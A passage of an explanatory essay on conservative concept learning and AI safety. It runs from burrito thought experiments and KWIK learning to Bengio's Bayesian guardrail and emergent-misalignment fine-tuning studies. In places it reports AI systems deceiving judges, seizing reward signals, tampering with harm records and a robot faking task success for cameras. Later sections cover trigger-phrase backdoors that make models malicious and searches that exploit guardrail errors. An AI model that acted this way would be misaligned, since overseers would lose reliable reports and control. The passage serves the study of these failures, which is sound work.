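Yudkowsky also wanted the system to be conservative about its methods. A conservative planner prefers plans that resemble ones people have already approved, or the ways such things normally come about. To make a burrito, it would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building molecular machines to assemble one. If an unusual method were better in some important way, the system could flag that step and ask the user before taking it.

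A narrow concept can conflict with a conservative plan. The narrowest burrito concept allows only exact copies of the examples, and a commenter on *Learning a concept using only positive examples* points out that copying a burrito atom by atom would require molecular machines.

Familiar methods can also be harmful. Yudkowsky considered a system whose goal is to produce smiles. It might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces if its concept of a smile were simple. With a narrow concept and a conservative plan, it would make real people smile, but it might do so by giving them heroin. Yudkowsky called this closer to the intended goal but not a solution.

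### Bits of unnaturalness

Jessica Taylor, the first author of the MIRI agenda, tried to measure how far a machine departs from its examples. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* describes a hypothetical factory that can print a burrito from a file listing the position of every atom. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power uses the files of real burritos to work out a distribution b, which gives the probability of each possible burrito. The machine could then draw a burrito at random from b and print it.

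The difficulty is that the factory may be able to print only some burritos. If these make up one eighth of the probability in b, Taylor says that restricting the machine to them adds 3 bits of unnaturalness, because 2³ = 8. More generally, suppose the machine draws its burritos from some other distribution q. The number of bits, k, is the logarithm to base 2 of the largest value of q(B)/b(B) for any burrito B. No burrito is then more than 2ᵏ times as probable under q as under b. If c(B) is the harm that burrito B does, which cannot be negative, it follows that

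Σ q(B)c(B) ≤ 2ᵏ · Σ b(B)c(B).

With k bits, the expected harm is at most 2ᵏ times that of a burrito drawn from b. If one natural burrito in a thousand makes someone ill, 3 bits raise the risk to at most 0.8%. With 20 bits the limit is over 100%, so it doesn't restrict the risk of ordinary illness. It can still be useful for disasters that are extremely improbable under b. If a burrito full of hostile machines has probability 10⁻¹⁵ under b, 20 bits raise this to at most about one in a billion.

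The same inequality limits the damage from searching. A machine that draws 1,000 burritos from b and prints the cheapest adds at most 10 bits, because no burrito can become more than 1,000 times as probable as it was under b. This limit does not apply if the machine searches every possible burrito instead.

Taylor listed several problems with the measure. It counts harmless differences as well as harmful ones. If the printed burritos have ten unrelated peculiarities, each found in one in a thousand natural burritos, they have about 100 bits of unnaturalness, and the limit on harm rises by a factor of 10³⁰. The bits also add up across burritos, so a hundred independent burritos with 3 bits each have 300 bits in total.

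Another problem is that small events can have remote effects. Making an ordinary burrito might change history for the worse, though it is just as likely to change it for the better. A single bit is enough to select only the half with bad effects. The inequality limits harms but does not protect the benefits that would normally balance them.

Taylor also considered a method much like the size principle. It looks for a simple set of good burritos and assumes that the examples are uniform random draws from that set. Taylor rejected it because the sampling assumption is too strong. People make burritos in kitchens rather than picking them at random from all the arrangements of atoms that would count as good burritos.

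Counting arrangements also gives odd results. Warm, messy food can be arranged in vastly more ways than a cold, regular crystal. Suppose the set of ordinary burritos has 2¹⁰⁰ members and a set of frozen crystalline ones has 2²⁰. Adding the crystals enlarges the concept by less than one part in 10²⁴, so the size principle barely penalises including them. If leaving them out takes even one extra word, the shortest message will include them. Taylor's variant, which makes simpler burritos more probable within the set, removes this bias but still assumes too much about where the examples came from.

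### The radioactive burrito

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gave a counterexample to the measure in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (2017). He supposes that a distant burst of gamma rays has raised the level of radioactive carbon-14 in food. All the example burritos come from this period, so the learned concept of a burrito includes being slightly radioactive. By the time the machine starts work, the radiation has faded, so the machine cannot make any burrito that the learner classifies as natural.

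Suppose that bits of foil ended up in some of the examples, so the learner has also concluded that burritos may contain metal. The machine could then fill a burrito with tiny metal machines that remove ordinary carbon-12 until the proportion of carbon-14 looks right, which would make the burrito more natural according to the measure.

Taylor replied that these burritos would surely be very unnatural, since natural ones contain no such machines. Armstrong agreed, but said they were only unnatural, whereas the learner had ruled out every normal burrito. Armstrong added that there might have been a better example.

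The strength of the objection depends on how the system uses the measure. Suppose that printing normal burritos scores 200 bits of unnaturalness and printing burritos full of machines scores 60. A system that always takes the least unnatural option will print the burritos full of machines, but one that refuses anything above 20 bits will print neither, and its owner will find out that something is wrong. The example still shows that a learner can be conservative about the wrong feature if that feature is the same in all the examples it learned from.

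### When to trust a classifier

Taylor applied the same idea to a classifier that can pass a question to a person. The system knows how common each kind of question was in training, p_train(x), and predicts how common it will be in use, p_test(x). It then uses the classifier's answer to question x with probability

min(1, d · p_train(x)/p_test(x)),

and otherwise asks the person. The constant d limits the expected harm from the classifier's mistakes.

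Suppose the questions are about whether burritos are safe. We choose units of harm so that the classifier's average harm per training question is at most 1, but we do not know which questions it gets wrong. We count asking a person as 20 units of harm.

| Ingredients | Share in training | Share in use | Chance of using the classifier (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 50% | 100% |
| Unusual | 10% | 30% | 100% |
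| Newly invented | 0.1% | 20% | 1.5% |

In the worst case, all the harm comes from newly invented ingredients. They were so rare in training that each question about them could lead to 1,000 units of harm without raising the average above 1. If the system always used the classifier, the expected harm would be 20% of 1,000, or 200 units per question. Always asking a person would count as 20 units. With Taylor's rule, the classifier's mistakes do at most 3 units of harm and asking adds 3.9, for a worst-case total of 6.9. No other value of d gives a lower worst-case total here.

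Neither of Taylor's proposals requires measuring the size of a concept, which was the main obstacle to Turner's penalty. But both depend on good estimates of probability, and the density models that Nalisnick and colleagues tested gave higher densities to some unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Taylor also found it worrying that the system still occasionally relies on the classifier for even the strangest questions. An irrelevant detail, such as a date on every question, would make all new questions differ from the training questions, so the system would ask about nearly everything. The analysis also doesn't cover cases where the system's answers affect which questions come next.

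### Would a good learner be careful anyway?

Christiano doubted that conservatism needed a special method. His first suggestion was to make whatever is most likely to be a burrito. Yudkowsky replied with an example in which the good burritos are fresh and the bad ones stale. The system might then make something far fresher than any real burrito. It might also learn to model the person who judges burritos, and design a strange object whose appearance makes that person certain it is a burrito.

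Whether Christiano's proposal avoids the extreme depends on the candidate rules. Suppose the system assigns 95% probability to the rule "fresher than 5" and 5% to "between 5 and 8". If both are strict yes-or-no rules, a burrito with a freshness of 7 is certain to qualify and one with a freshness of 20 has a 95% chance, so the system stays in the familiar range. But suppose the broad rule is a matter of degree, giving a burrito a 90% chance of qualifying at 7 and a 99.9% chance at 20. The overall chance is then 90.5% at 7 and 94.9% at 20, so the system goes to the extreme. Yudkowsky accepted that considering enough rules might produce conservatism, but thought that aiming for it directly might be easier.

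Three days later Christiano distinguished two situations. In the first, we hope the system will extend the concept "burrito" to new cases as we intended, which Christiano felt hopeless about. In the second, a procedure can decide whether something is a burrito, given enough time, and whatever passes is a burrito by definition. The system then only has to avoid mistakes about what will pass.

If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, a system can learn it and use it to earn a high reward. Suppose the system gains 1 point for a burrito that passes and loses 1,000 for one that fails. A conventional burrito with a 99.99% chance of passing earns about 0.9 points on average, while a strange one with a 99% chance loses about 9. The system will make the conventional burrito even if no one programmed it to be conservative. Christiano concluded that researchers could leave this part of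 the problem to the learning algorithm.

Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano was assuming a tamper-proof judge that knew about every poison. If the system can seize control of the reward signal, or use a poison unknown to the judge's designers, the penalty for mistakes will not deter it. Yudkowsky thought that generalising cautiously from a few good burritos should be much simpler than building such a judge. This follows from his argument to another commenter that training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. A penalty applies only to faults that somebody detects, whereas a narrow concept might exclude an unknown poison because no example contained it.

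Christiano replied that the judge might need to be only modestly more capable than the system it judges. A judge that checks a random 1% of the burritos can use 50 times as much computation on each as the system used to make it, while increasing the total computation by only half. The judge could also examine each step of a plan before the system carries it out, and inspect the system's internal calculations. The system might still find a way to deceive the judge that the judge had not considered. Christiano called this the biggest open problem for the approach.

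They also disagreed about when anyone would find out who was right. In the discussion on Arbital, Christiano said that the difficulty of these problems for a learning system is an empirical question, and that hand-coded solutions have a poor record compared with learned ones. Yudkowsky worried that the answer might come too late, because a simple system could pass every test on problems like those in its training and fail only once it was powerful enough to do great harm. He did not object to trying both approaches.

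Christiano's argument seems right when a judge can recognise every serious mistake and mistakes have significant consequences. But relying on the judge gives no protection when the judge has the same blind spots as the examples.

### Searching inside a narrow concept

Yudkowsky warned that even a simple, narrow concept may have a few dangerous members, and that a powerful enough search for the best member by some other standard may find one. If one member in a billion is harmful, picking the best of a thousand random members gives at most a one in a million chance of harm, but picking the best of all the members could make harm certain.

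Arbital suggests two further precautions. The system could show the user any unusual result before acting on it, though the user may fail to spot the danger. The definition of "conservative" could also exclude anything that is the only member with some special property the search was looking for. But anything the system plans is special in at least one way, because the system planned it, so this definition might exclude everything.

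Searching does no harm if the learned concept lies entirely inside the true one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's sentence generator relied on this. Once its language was part of the true language, any sentence it picked was correct. The closure of a set of correct examples also lies inside the true concept if the true rule is among the candidates. But nobody has a list of candidate rules for burritos that is known to contain the true one.

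### Candidates who change in order to qualify

A related problem arises when the people being classified do the searching. In *PAC Learning with Improvements*, Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025) studied rules such as the pass mark in a hiring test. Applicants who fall short can raise their scores a little by improving their skills. The learner makes an error if, after any improvement, its rule accepts an unqualified applicant or rejects a qualified one.

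Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, applicants who score at least 60 are qualified, and anyone can improve by up to 5 points. The table shows the share of applicants who get the wrong result at different pass marks.

| Pass mark | Errors if nobody improves | Errors after improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 2% | 7% |
| 60 | 0% | 0% |
| 63 | 3% | 0% |

With a pass mark of 58, applicants who score between 53 and 58 improve just enough to pass and are still unqualified. With a pass mark of 63, everyone who passes is qualified, and every qualified applicant can pass with some effort. Setting the mark slightly too high does no damage by this measure, which ignores the effort, but setting it slightly too low leads to more mistakes.

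The learner can therefore set the pass mark at the lowest score of any qualified applicant it has seen. That pass mark makes no errors if it is 65 or less, and 59 random examples give a 95% chance that it will be. In ordinary learning, no finite number of examples would guarantee a perfect pass mark with that confidence. Attias and colleagues proved that the closure algorithm works for every intersection-closed family with a finite VC dimension, whatever changes people can make.

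They also showed how much harm one bad case can do. Suppose everyone who scores from 25 to 75 is qualified, except at one exact score. That score is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, and the learner never sees it. People inside the range cannot change their scores, but people outside it can move to any score. If the learner accepts more than a quarter of all scores, there is at least an even chance that it has accepted the bad one, and in the worst case everyone outside the range, half of all applicants, moves there. If it accepts fewer, it rejects at least half of the qualified applicants, or a quarter of all applicants. Either way, its expected error is at least 25%. In ordinary learning, a single missed score would add nothing to the error. Here, people act like Yudkowsky's powerful search because they are assumed to move wherever they cause the most error.

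*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which a learner that must output one of the candidate rules can succeed for all possible changes. The family of candidate rules must have a finite VC dimension, and for every sample with at least one negative example, one of the rules that fit the sample must lie inside all the others. Samples with only positive examples are exempt because if a large sample contains no unqualified people, nearly everyone is probably qualified and any fitting rule works.

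If the learner may output any rule, even the bare list can work. Sharma and Sun proved that accepting only the exact cases already seen to be qualified gives low error, provided that nearly all qualified people can reach one of those cases. The list rejected every new number in Yudkowsky's puzzle, but here the people it rejects can change to match a case on it. This approach may need an enormous number of examples if people differ in many ways and can change only slightly.

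Attias and colleagues tested the idea on data about incomes, course results and law students, and on one artificial dataset. They compared ordinary neural networks with networks trained to count false positives more heavily, and simulated rejected people changing their features to gain acceptance. The cautious networks often started with more errors, but their errors fell faster as people could change more, and reached zero on the artificial data. On the course results, the extra weight left too many false positives at the start, and the false positive rate rose as people changed their features to resemble those cases.

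These experiments are only a rough guide to real improvement. To decide who was truly qualified after a change, Attias and colleagues used a decision tree fitted to the whole dataset. When they tested such trees on people left out of the fitting, the trees correctly predicted only 60% of the course results.

The case for caution also depends on the changes being real. If applicants can only pretend to have better skills, accepting a single qualified case lets every unqualified applicant within reach imitate it. Sharma and Sun point out that letting people change more then generally increases the error, whereas with real improvement it can only reduce the error of the bare list. Finn's robot is an example of faking, because it made the block look to the cameras as if it were in the slot without putting it there.

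## Tanks in photographs and coins in a game: acting only where the fitting explanations agree

Most of the methods described so far choose one rule and try to keep it narrow. A learner can instead keep every plausible rule that fits the facts, act where those rules agree, and ask someone or hold back where they disagree. The learner then doesn't have to decide how narrow a rule should be, but someone still has to decide which rules count as plausible.

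A famous story about tanks shows why this might help. As Taylor and colleagues tell it, the US Army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones in photographs. The network did so well after so little training that the researchers became suspicious. They found that all the Soviet photographs were taken on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network was telling them apart by brightness.

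The story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many contradictory versions. In some, the network has to find tanks hidden in a forest, and the misleading clue may be the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. The most likely origin is a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

The tank story still illustrates the problem. "Soviet tanks are the ones of this type" and "Soviet tanks are the ones in bright pictures" both fit every photograph, but they give different answers for an American tank on a sunny day. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would detect this conflict and request a label, a problem they called inductive ambiguity identification. A Bayesian classifier could do this if one of its variables represented whether brightness matters, but they thought finding the right variables would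 be hard in practice.

### A coin at the end of every level

Researchers have measured the same kind of failure in CoinRun, a video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player's character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The level ends when the character collects the coin or hits an obstacle.

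In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels of a game. In every level, the coin was next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the network on levels with the coin in a random place. It still avoided enemies and obstacles well, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

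A score alone can hide this. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the trained agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The coin is often on the way to the right, so the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so the agent could not have learned from the rewards which one was the goal. To find out what it had learned, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept running right every time. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates near the wall, and seeing a coin made no clear difference to them. So one part of the agent had learned to move right and another to value reaching the wall, and neither had learned to seek the coin.

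The same team trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Here the right choice is unclear, because nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level could cope with coins anywhere. But engineers can only vary features they have thought of. They would take photographs on more days, for example, only if they knew that the weather might mislead a tank classifier.

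An agent that kept both goals in mind could notice the problem without this help. In the training levels, the same actions serve both goals. In a test level, the goals conflict once the coin is within reach, because collecting it ends the level. The agent should ask at that point which goal to pursue. An agent with a single narrow goal, such as "get a coin that is next to the end wall", would find nothing worth doing in most test levels and would have no reason to ask.

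### Answering only when every rule agrees

The "knows what it knows" framework of Li and colleagues turns this idea into a guarantee by requiring every definite answer to be correct. The learner starts with a set of rules, one of which is correct, and an opponent chooses the inputs. Whenever the learner says "I don't know", it finds out the answer, but the number of times it says this must stay below a limit fixed in advance.

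If the set of rules is finite and the learner receives only correct answers to its questions, it answers whenever all the remaining rules agree. When they disagree, it asks for the answer and discards the rules that were wrong. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with N rules asks at most N − 1 questions.

In Li and colleagues' example, one regular at a bar, the instigator, starts a fight whenever they are present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. If the regulars are Ann, Ben and Cal, there are six possible rules, one for each way to assign the two roles. On the first night Ann and Ben come in. The two rules in which Cal is the peacemaker predict a fight and the other four predict peace, so the learner asks. A fight breaks out, which leaves only those two rules. On the second night Ann and Cal come in. Both rules predict peace, so the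 learner can predict this with certainty although it has never seen this pair together. On the third night Ann is alone and the rules disagree, so the learner asks again. There is no fight, so Ben must be the instigator. With ten regulars there would be 90 rules and at most 89 questions, while a learner that memorised the result for each group of regulars might have to ask about all 1,024 groups.

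They also show what an agent can lose by settling on one rule too soon. An agent makes repeated trips across a map with three routes. Each road has some of the features *a*, *b* and *c*, and its cost is the sum of fixed but unknown charges for those features. The agent first takes the middle route and learns that a road with all three features costs 3 and a road with only *a* costs 1. It might naturally guess that every charge is 1, in which case the middle route looks cheapest and the agent takes it forever.

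A learner that keeps every possible set of charges knows only that *b* and *c* add up to 2. It can therefore tell that the bottom route, which includes a road with just those two features, costs more than the middle one. But the top route ends with two roads that have only *c*, whose cost it doesn't know. The learner tries them and discovers that *c* is free, which makes the top route the cheapest.

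The framework's guarantee holds even when an opponent picks every input, so *Ambiguity Detection*, an earlier version of Turner's post, was wrong to object that the framework assumes independent inputs from a single distribution. If the Soviets repainted their tanks to confuse the classifier, the guarantee would still hold as long as one of the remaining rules classified the repainted tanks correctly. The framework's weaknesses are the number of questions it asks and its need for the correct rule to be in the set.

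For a yes-or-no concept, the closure is the set of cases that every remaining rule includes. In the insulin example, a machine that acts only on a unanimous "yes" therefore acts on the same cases as one that uses the smallest rectangle. Unlike that machine, it can also ask about cases outside the closure, and each "yes" it receives enlarges the region where it can act.

Even simple rules can require an enormous number of questions. Suppose the safe doses of a drug run from zero up to an unknown limit, which is one of 2²⁰ (about a million) whole numbers. An opponent who presents the doses from highest to lowest can make the learner ask about every dose but zero, because each answer eliminates only one possible limit. If the learner could choose the doses, 20 questions would be enough.

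Sayedi and colleagues found that allowing a single mistake reduces the worst case from N − 1 questions to about √(2N), or roughly 1,450 here. Their learner goes with the majority when only a few rules give a different answer, and asks when the minority is large. This is worthwhile if the mistake is harmless, but if the learner is choosing doses of a drug, the one mistake might kill someone.

If the candidate rules include every possible set of photographs, the learner has to request a label for every new photograph, as Mitchell's learner does. If the candidates are too limited, they may all agree on a wrong answer. A tank classifier whose only candidates were brightness and the colour of the sky would misclassify an American tank on a sunny day without requesting a label. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) extended the framework to cases where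 no candidate is correct. However, according to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels needed may then grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules.

### Listening only to the leading hypotheses

If the learner acts only when all the fitting rules agree, a single rule that disagrees can force it to ask a question, however contrived that rule is. A Bayesian learner can instead weight each rule and ignore those with very little weight. If shorter rules start with more weight, the learner hesitates only over rules that are simple enough.

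*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that holds many models of how the world responds to its actions. The agent selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then picks the plan whose worst result across those models is best.

Suppose three models have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. A risky plan earns 0.9 under the first two and nothing under the third, while a safe plan earns 0.6 under all three. The risky plan has the higher weighted average, 0.81 compared with 0.6. With β at 95%, the agent has to consider all three models, so it chooses the safe plan. With β at 85%, it ignores the least probable model and chooses the risky plan.

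An agent this pessimistic would hardly explore, so it has a mentor, who may be a person. It lets the mentor decide when its beliefs suggest that the mentor might do much better than its own worst-case estimate. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the chance that it asks the mentor falls to zero. They also proved that a high enough β makes it very unlikely that the agent will ever be the first to cause a given kind of event, such as an explosion. The designers have to choose β, but they don't have to know which events to worry about. The guarantee no longer covers a kind of event once the mentor has caused it.

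The proof assumes that the true model of the world is one of the agent's candidates. These can include every model that a computer could simulate, but then no computer can do the calculation exactly. The guarantee also applies equally to good and bad new events, so an agent that satisfies it might never be the first to cure a disease.

An imitator can use disagreement between its models more directly, to decide how often to ask for help. The learner in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) holds many models of how a human demonstrator behaves. It ranks them by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If it keeps two models,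 and they give the demonstrator a 70% and a 50% chance of turning left rather than right, the imitator turns left with probability 50%, turns right with probability 30%, and asks with probability 20%.

They tested the imitator on an invented travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three clients who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the employee. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation in only about three eighths of the time steps, so it asked for help in roughly 4% of the steps that called for one.

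The theory guarantees much less. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, as in this test, and equal starting weights for the models, the chance that the true model ever drops out of the leading group is at most one in 190 million. But the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities is bounded only by about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to limit questions in practice. A smaller α strengthens the safety guarantee but weakens the limit on questions. Cohen and colleagues call the worst-case dependence on these quantities disappointing and say it may be improvable. They also acknowledge that no set of models is likely to contain a real person's exact behaviour.

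### Bounding the harm with three theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a guardrail that checks another system's actions. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true, though nobody knows which. A majority vote may miss a danger that only the correct member sees. If the committee instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, it cannot underestimate the danger. To stop far-fetched theories from blocking everything, the guardrail considers only the leading ones, chosen with the same fraction α as in the imitator.

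Suppose a machine wants to put a new sweetener in a burrito, and three theories about the sweetener fit the evidence so far.

| Theory | Current weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless to nearly everyone | 70% | 0.1% |
| Mildly toxic to some people | 25% | 2% |
| Toxic when heated | 5% | 40% |

The weighted average is 2.6%, so a guardrail that allowed any risk below 5% would let the machine go ahead. Bengio and colleagues' bound can give a different answer. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

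true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any leading theory,

provided that α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory. The bound then holds at every step, even if the data do not come from a fixed source.

If each theory started with a weight of one third and we want 90% confidence, α has to be below 0.033. With α at 0.03, "toxic when heated" stays among the leading theories because its 5% share of the total weight is above 3%. The bound is then 40%, and the guardrail blocks the sweetener. If 80% confidence were enough, α could be 0.06. That theory would drop out, the bound would fall to 2%, and the guardrail would allow the sweetener. If the sweetener is toxic when heated, the 2% bound is too low by a factor of 20.

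Gathering more evidence is a better way to lower the bound. If tests reduced the weight of "toxic when heated" to 1%, that explanation would drop out even with α at 0.03, and the bound would be 2% with 90% confidence.

A simpler version, for independent data from a fixed source, multiplies each theory's weight by its probability of harm and uses the theory with the highest product. In the table this is again "toxic when heated", so the bound is 40%. This version is certain to hold eventually, but we can't tell from the theorem how much data that takes.

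Starting weights of one third are high. If shorter theories start with more weight and the true one takes 20 bits to describe, its prior weight may be about one in a million. For 90% confidence, α must then be below about one in ten million, so theories with almost no support can block an action. The more complicated the truth might be, the lower α must be, and the more far-fetched the theories that can block an action.

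Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes and kills the agent if a payout is too high. The agent seeks high payouts, so its goal conflicts with safety. The machine had 1,024 possible payout patterns, and each game lasted up to 25 pulls. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every pull, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a large α, the agent often died. For values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the weighted average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. The test therefore supports the claim that the bound can prevent harm, but not that it does so while giving up less reward than averaging does.

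The method can also allow for the difference between harm and recorded harm. While the records are accurate, "this causes harm" and "this causes a report of harm" fit the data equally well, just as a sandwich and a picture of one produced the same readings from Taylor and colleagues' sensors. With a small enough α, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories until the first inaccurate record. If the correct theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with them.

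### Scientist AI

Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build a system along these lines, which he calls Scientist AI. It is meant to hold many explanations of the data, with more weight on those that are simpler and predict the data well, and to report probabilities instead of pursuing goals. It could then serve as a guardrail for AI agents built by others.

In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument for the design and summarised it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the system could learn to explain what people write without adopting their aims or errors. Training would reward it for explanatory power and never for the consequences of its answers, so it would have no incentive to give a false answer for the sake of its effects. LawZero concludes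 that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system, because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers.

This result is about a design. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, were still building the honest system.

Bengio and colleagues raise some of the strongest objections themselves, in their list of open problems. Nobody can calculate the weights of all the theories exactly, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and it would make errors. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will accept may find those errors, much as a search for the cheapest burrito may find the one bad item that the concept includes. The guardrail could also be far too cautious, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and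 still treat harmless actions as harmful. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help reduce this excess caution.

Even an honest predictor needs the right theories. If all its theories leave out heating, it will report a low risk for the sweetener. The 2024 theorems assume that the true theory has some weight from the start. Bengio and colleagues hope that later work can replace this assumption with a weaker condition on partial explanations.

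Cost is another obstacle. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero therefore hoped to demonstrate the method with open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading systems. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio had become increasingly confident that the technical problem could be solved in a reasonable time, but acknowledged that most leading companies were still betting on autonomous agents because these promise quicker profits. Bengio also warned that someone could misuse even a safe method, so it would need strong governance.

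## Language models fine-tuned on narrow tasks

Adapting a language model to a task normally produces one model, not a weighted set of possible explanations of the training examples. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a few thousand examples, each consisting of a prompt and the response the model should learn to give. Suppose every prompt asks for computer code, and every response contains a security flaw with no warning. The rule "write insecure code when asked for code" fits these examples, but so does "behave badly in general".

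The training objective does not penalise the broader rule, just as it did not penalise the half-line cat classifier for accepting distant inputs. For n examples with prompts xᵢ and responses yᵢ, fine-tuning usually minimises the average log loss,

−(1/n) · Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the response after reading the prompt. If "I'm bored" is not among the prompts, the model's answer to it appears nowhere in the sum.

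Including ordinary conversations in the training data would change this. Suppose the broad rule, "behave badly", takes 10 bits to describe, and the narrow rule takes 15 more because it adds the condition "only when asked for code". Both rules predict the insecure code equally well, so no number of coding examples can offset the extra 15 bits. But if the broad rule gives a bad answer to a fifth of ordinary prompts, each good answer in the data takes about 0.32 bits more to encode under that rule, and 47 good answers are enough to offset the 15 bits.

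### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues published an experiment of this kind in February 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they adapted an existing dataset into 6,000 requests for code, such as a function that copies a file, each with a response containing a vulnerability. The data did not label the code as insecure. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on these examples, then asked them questions unrelated to code.

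The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected. It also said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis and gave dangerous advice to people who said they were bored. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned if its behaviour conflicts with what its developers and users want. The table lists the main versions of the experiment, some of them taken from The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

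| Fine-tuning data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| 6,000 insecure responses, no warning | Bad answers 20% of the time on selected questions, 5.9% on a larger set |
| Only 500 different insecure responses | Little misalignment |
| Secure responses to the same requests | No misalignment |
| Insecure responses that users requested for teaching | No misalignment |
| Insecure responses only after a trigger phrase | Normal without the phrase, strongly misaligned with it |
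| Sequences of numbers such as 666 and 1488 | Misaligned |

The original GPT-4o almost never gave bad answers to these questions. After the same training, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, gave fewer bad answers than the fine-tuned GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked for code. Open models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, also became misaligned.

The teaching version is the most informative control because its responses contain the same insecure code and only the requests differ. If a teacher has asked for flawed code, "do what the user asks" explains the response, so the model can fit the data without becoming malicious. The flaw looks more like sabotage when nobody has asked for it.

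Betley and colleagues also compared their insecure-code model with a "jailbroken" one fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often but gave many more malicious answers to innocent questions, so it had learned something other than obedience. It also rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40.

### A trigger phrase

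In the trigger version, the model wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) built a similar dataset in *Inoculation Prompting*, with 6,000 insecure responses to requests with a trigger and 6,000 secure responses to requests without it. The explanation "behave badly in general" no longer fits, because half the examples contradict it. The model learned the condition and gave aligned answers when the trigger was absent.

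This shows that a language model can learn to misbehave in some contexts and not others when the data contain examples of both. But with the trigger present, the model still gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It had learned something like "behave badly when the trigger appears", which covers fewer prompts than "behave badly in general" but far more kinds of behaviour than "write insecure code".

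A model can learn to misbehave mainly when a certain instruction is present, even if its training data contains no good answers for contrast. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three open models on bad medical advice alone, with every prompt telling the model to put its response between start and end tags. The rule "always behave badly" fitted this data perfectly, but the models gave misaligned answers to between 0% and 1% of test questions without the instruction, and to between 12.2% and 22.8% with it. Adding good medical advice to the data made little difference.

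The boundary was approximate. For one model, rewording the instruction cut misaligned answers from 21.8% to 10–11%. In another version, which trained the model to begin each response with "it looks like a duck", asking for "it quacks like a duck" produced even more misalignment than asking for the original phrase. The boundary was weaker for models trained on risky financial advice, which gave misaligned answers to 6–16% of questions even without the instruction.

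It is not clear why these models treated the instruction as a condition when models trained on medical advice without it did not treat the medical topic as one. Each feature was present in every prompt of the relevant training set. Saxena does not settle the question. One possible reason is that the instruction also changed the responses. A model that always writes a tag or a duck phrase just before bad advice has a cue for that advice that ordinary answers lack.

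### Facts, tastes and bad advice

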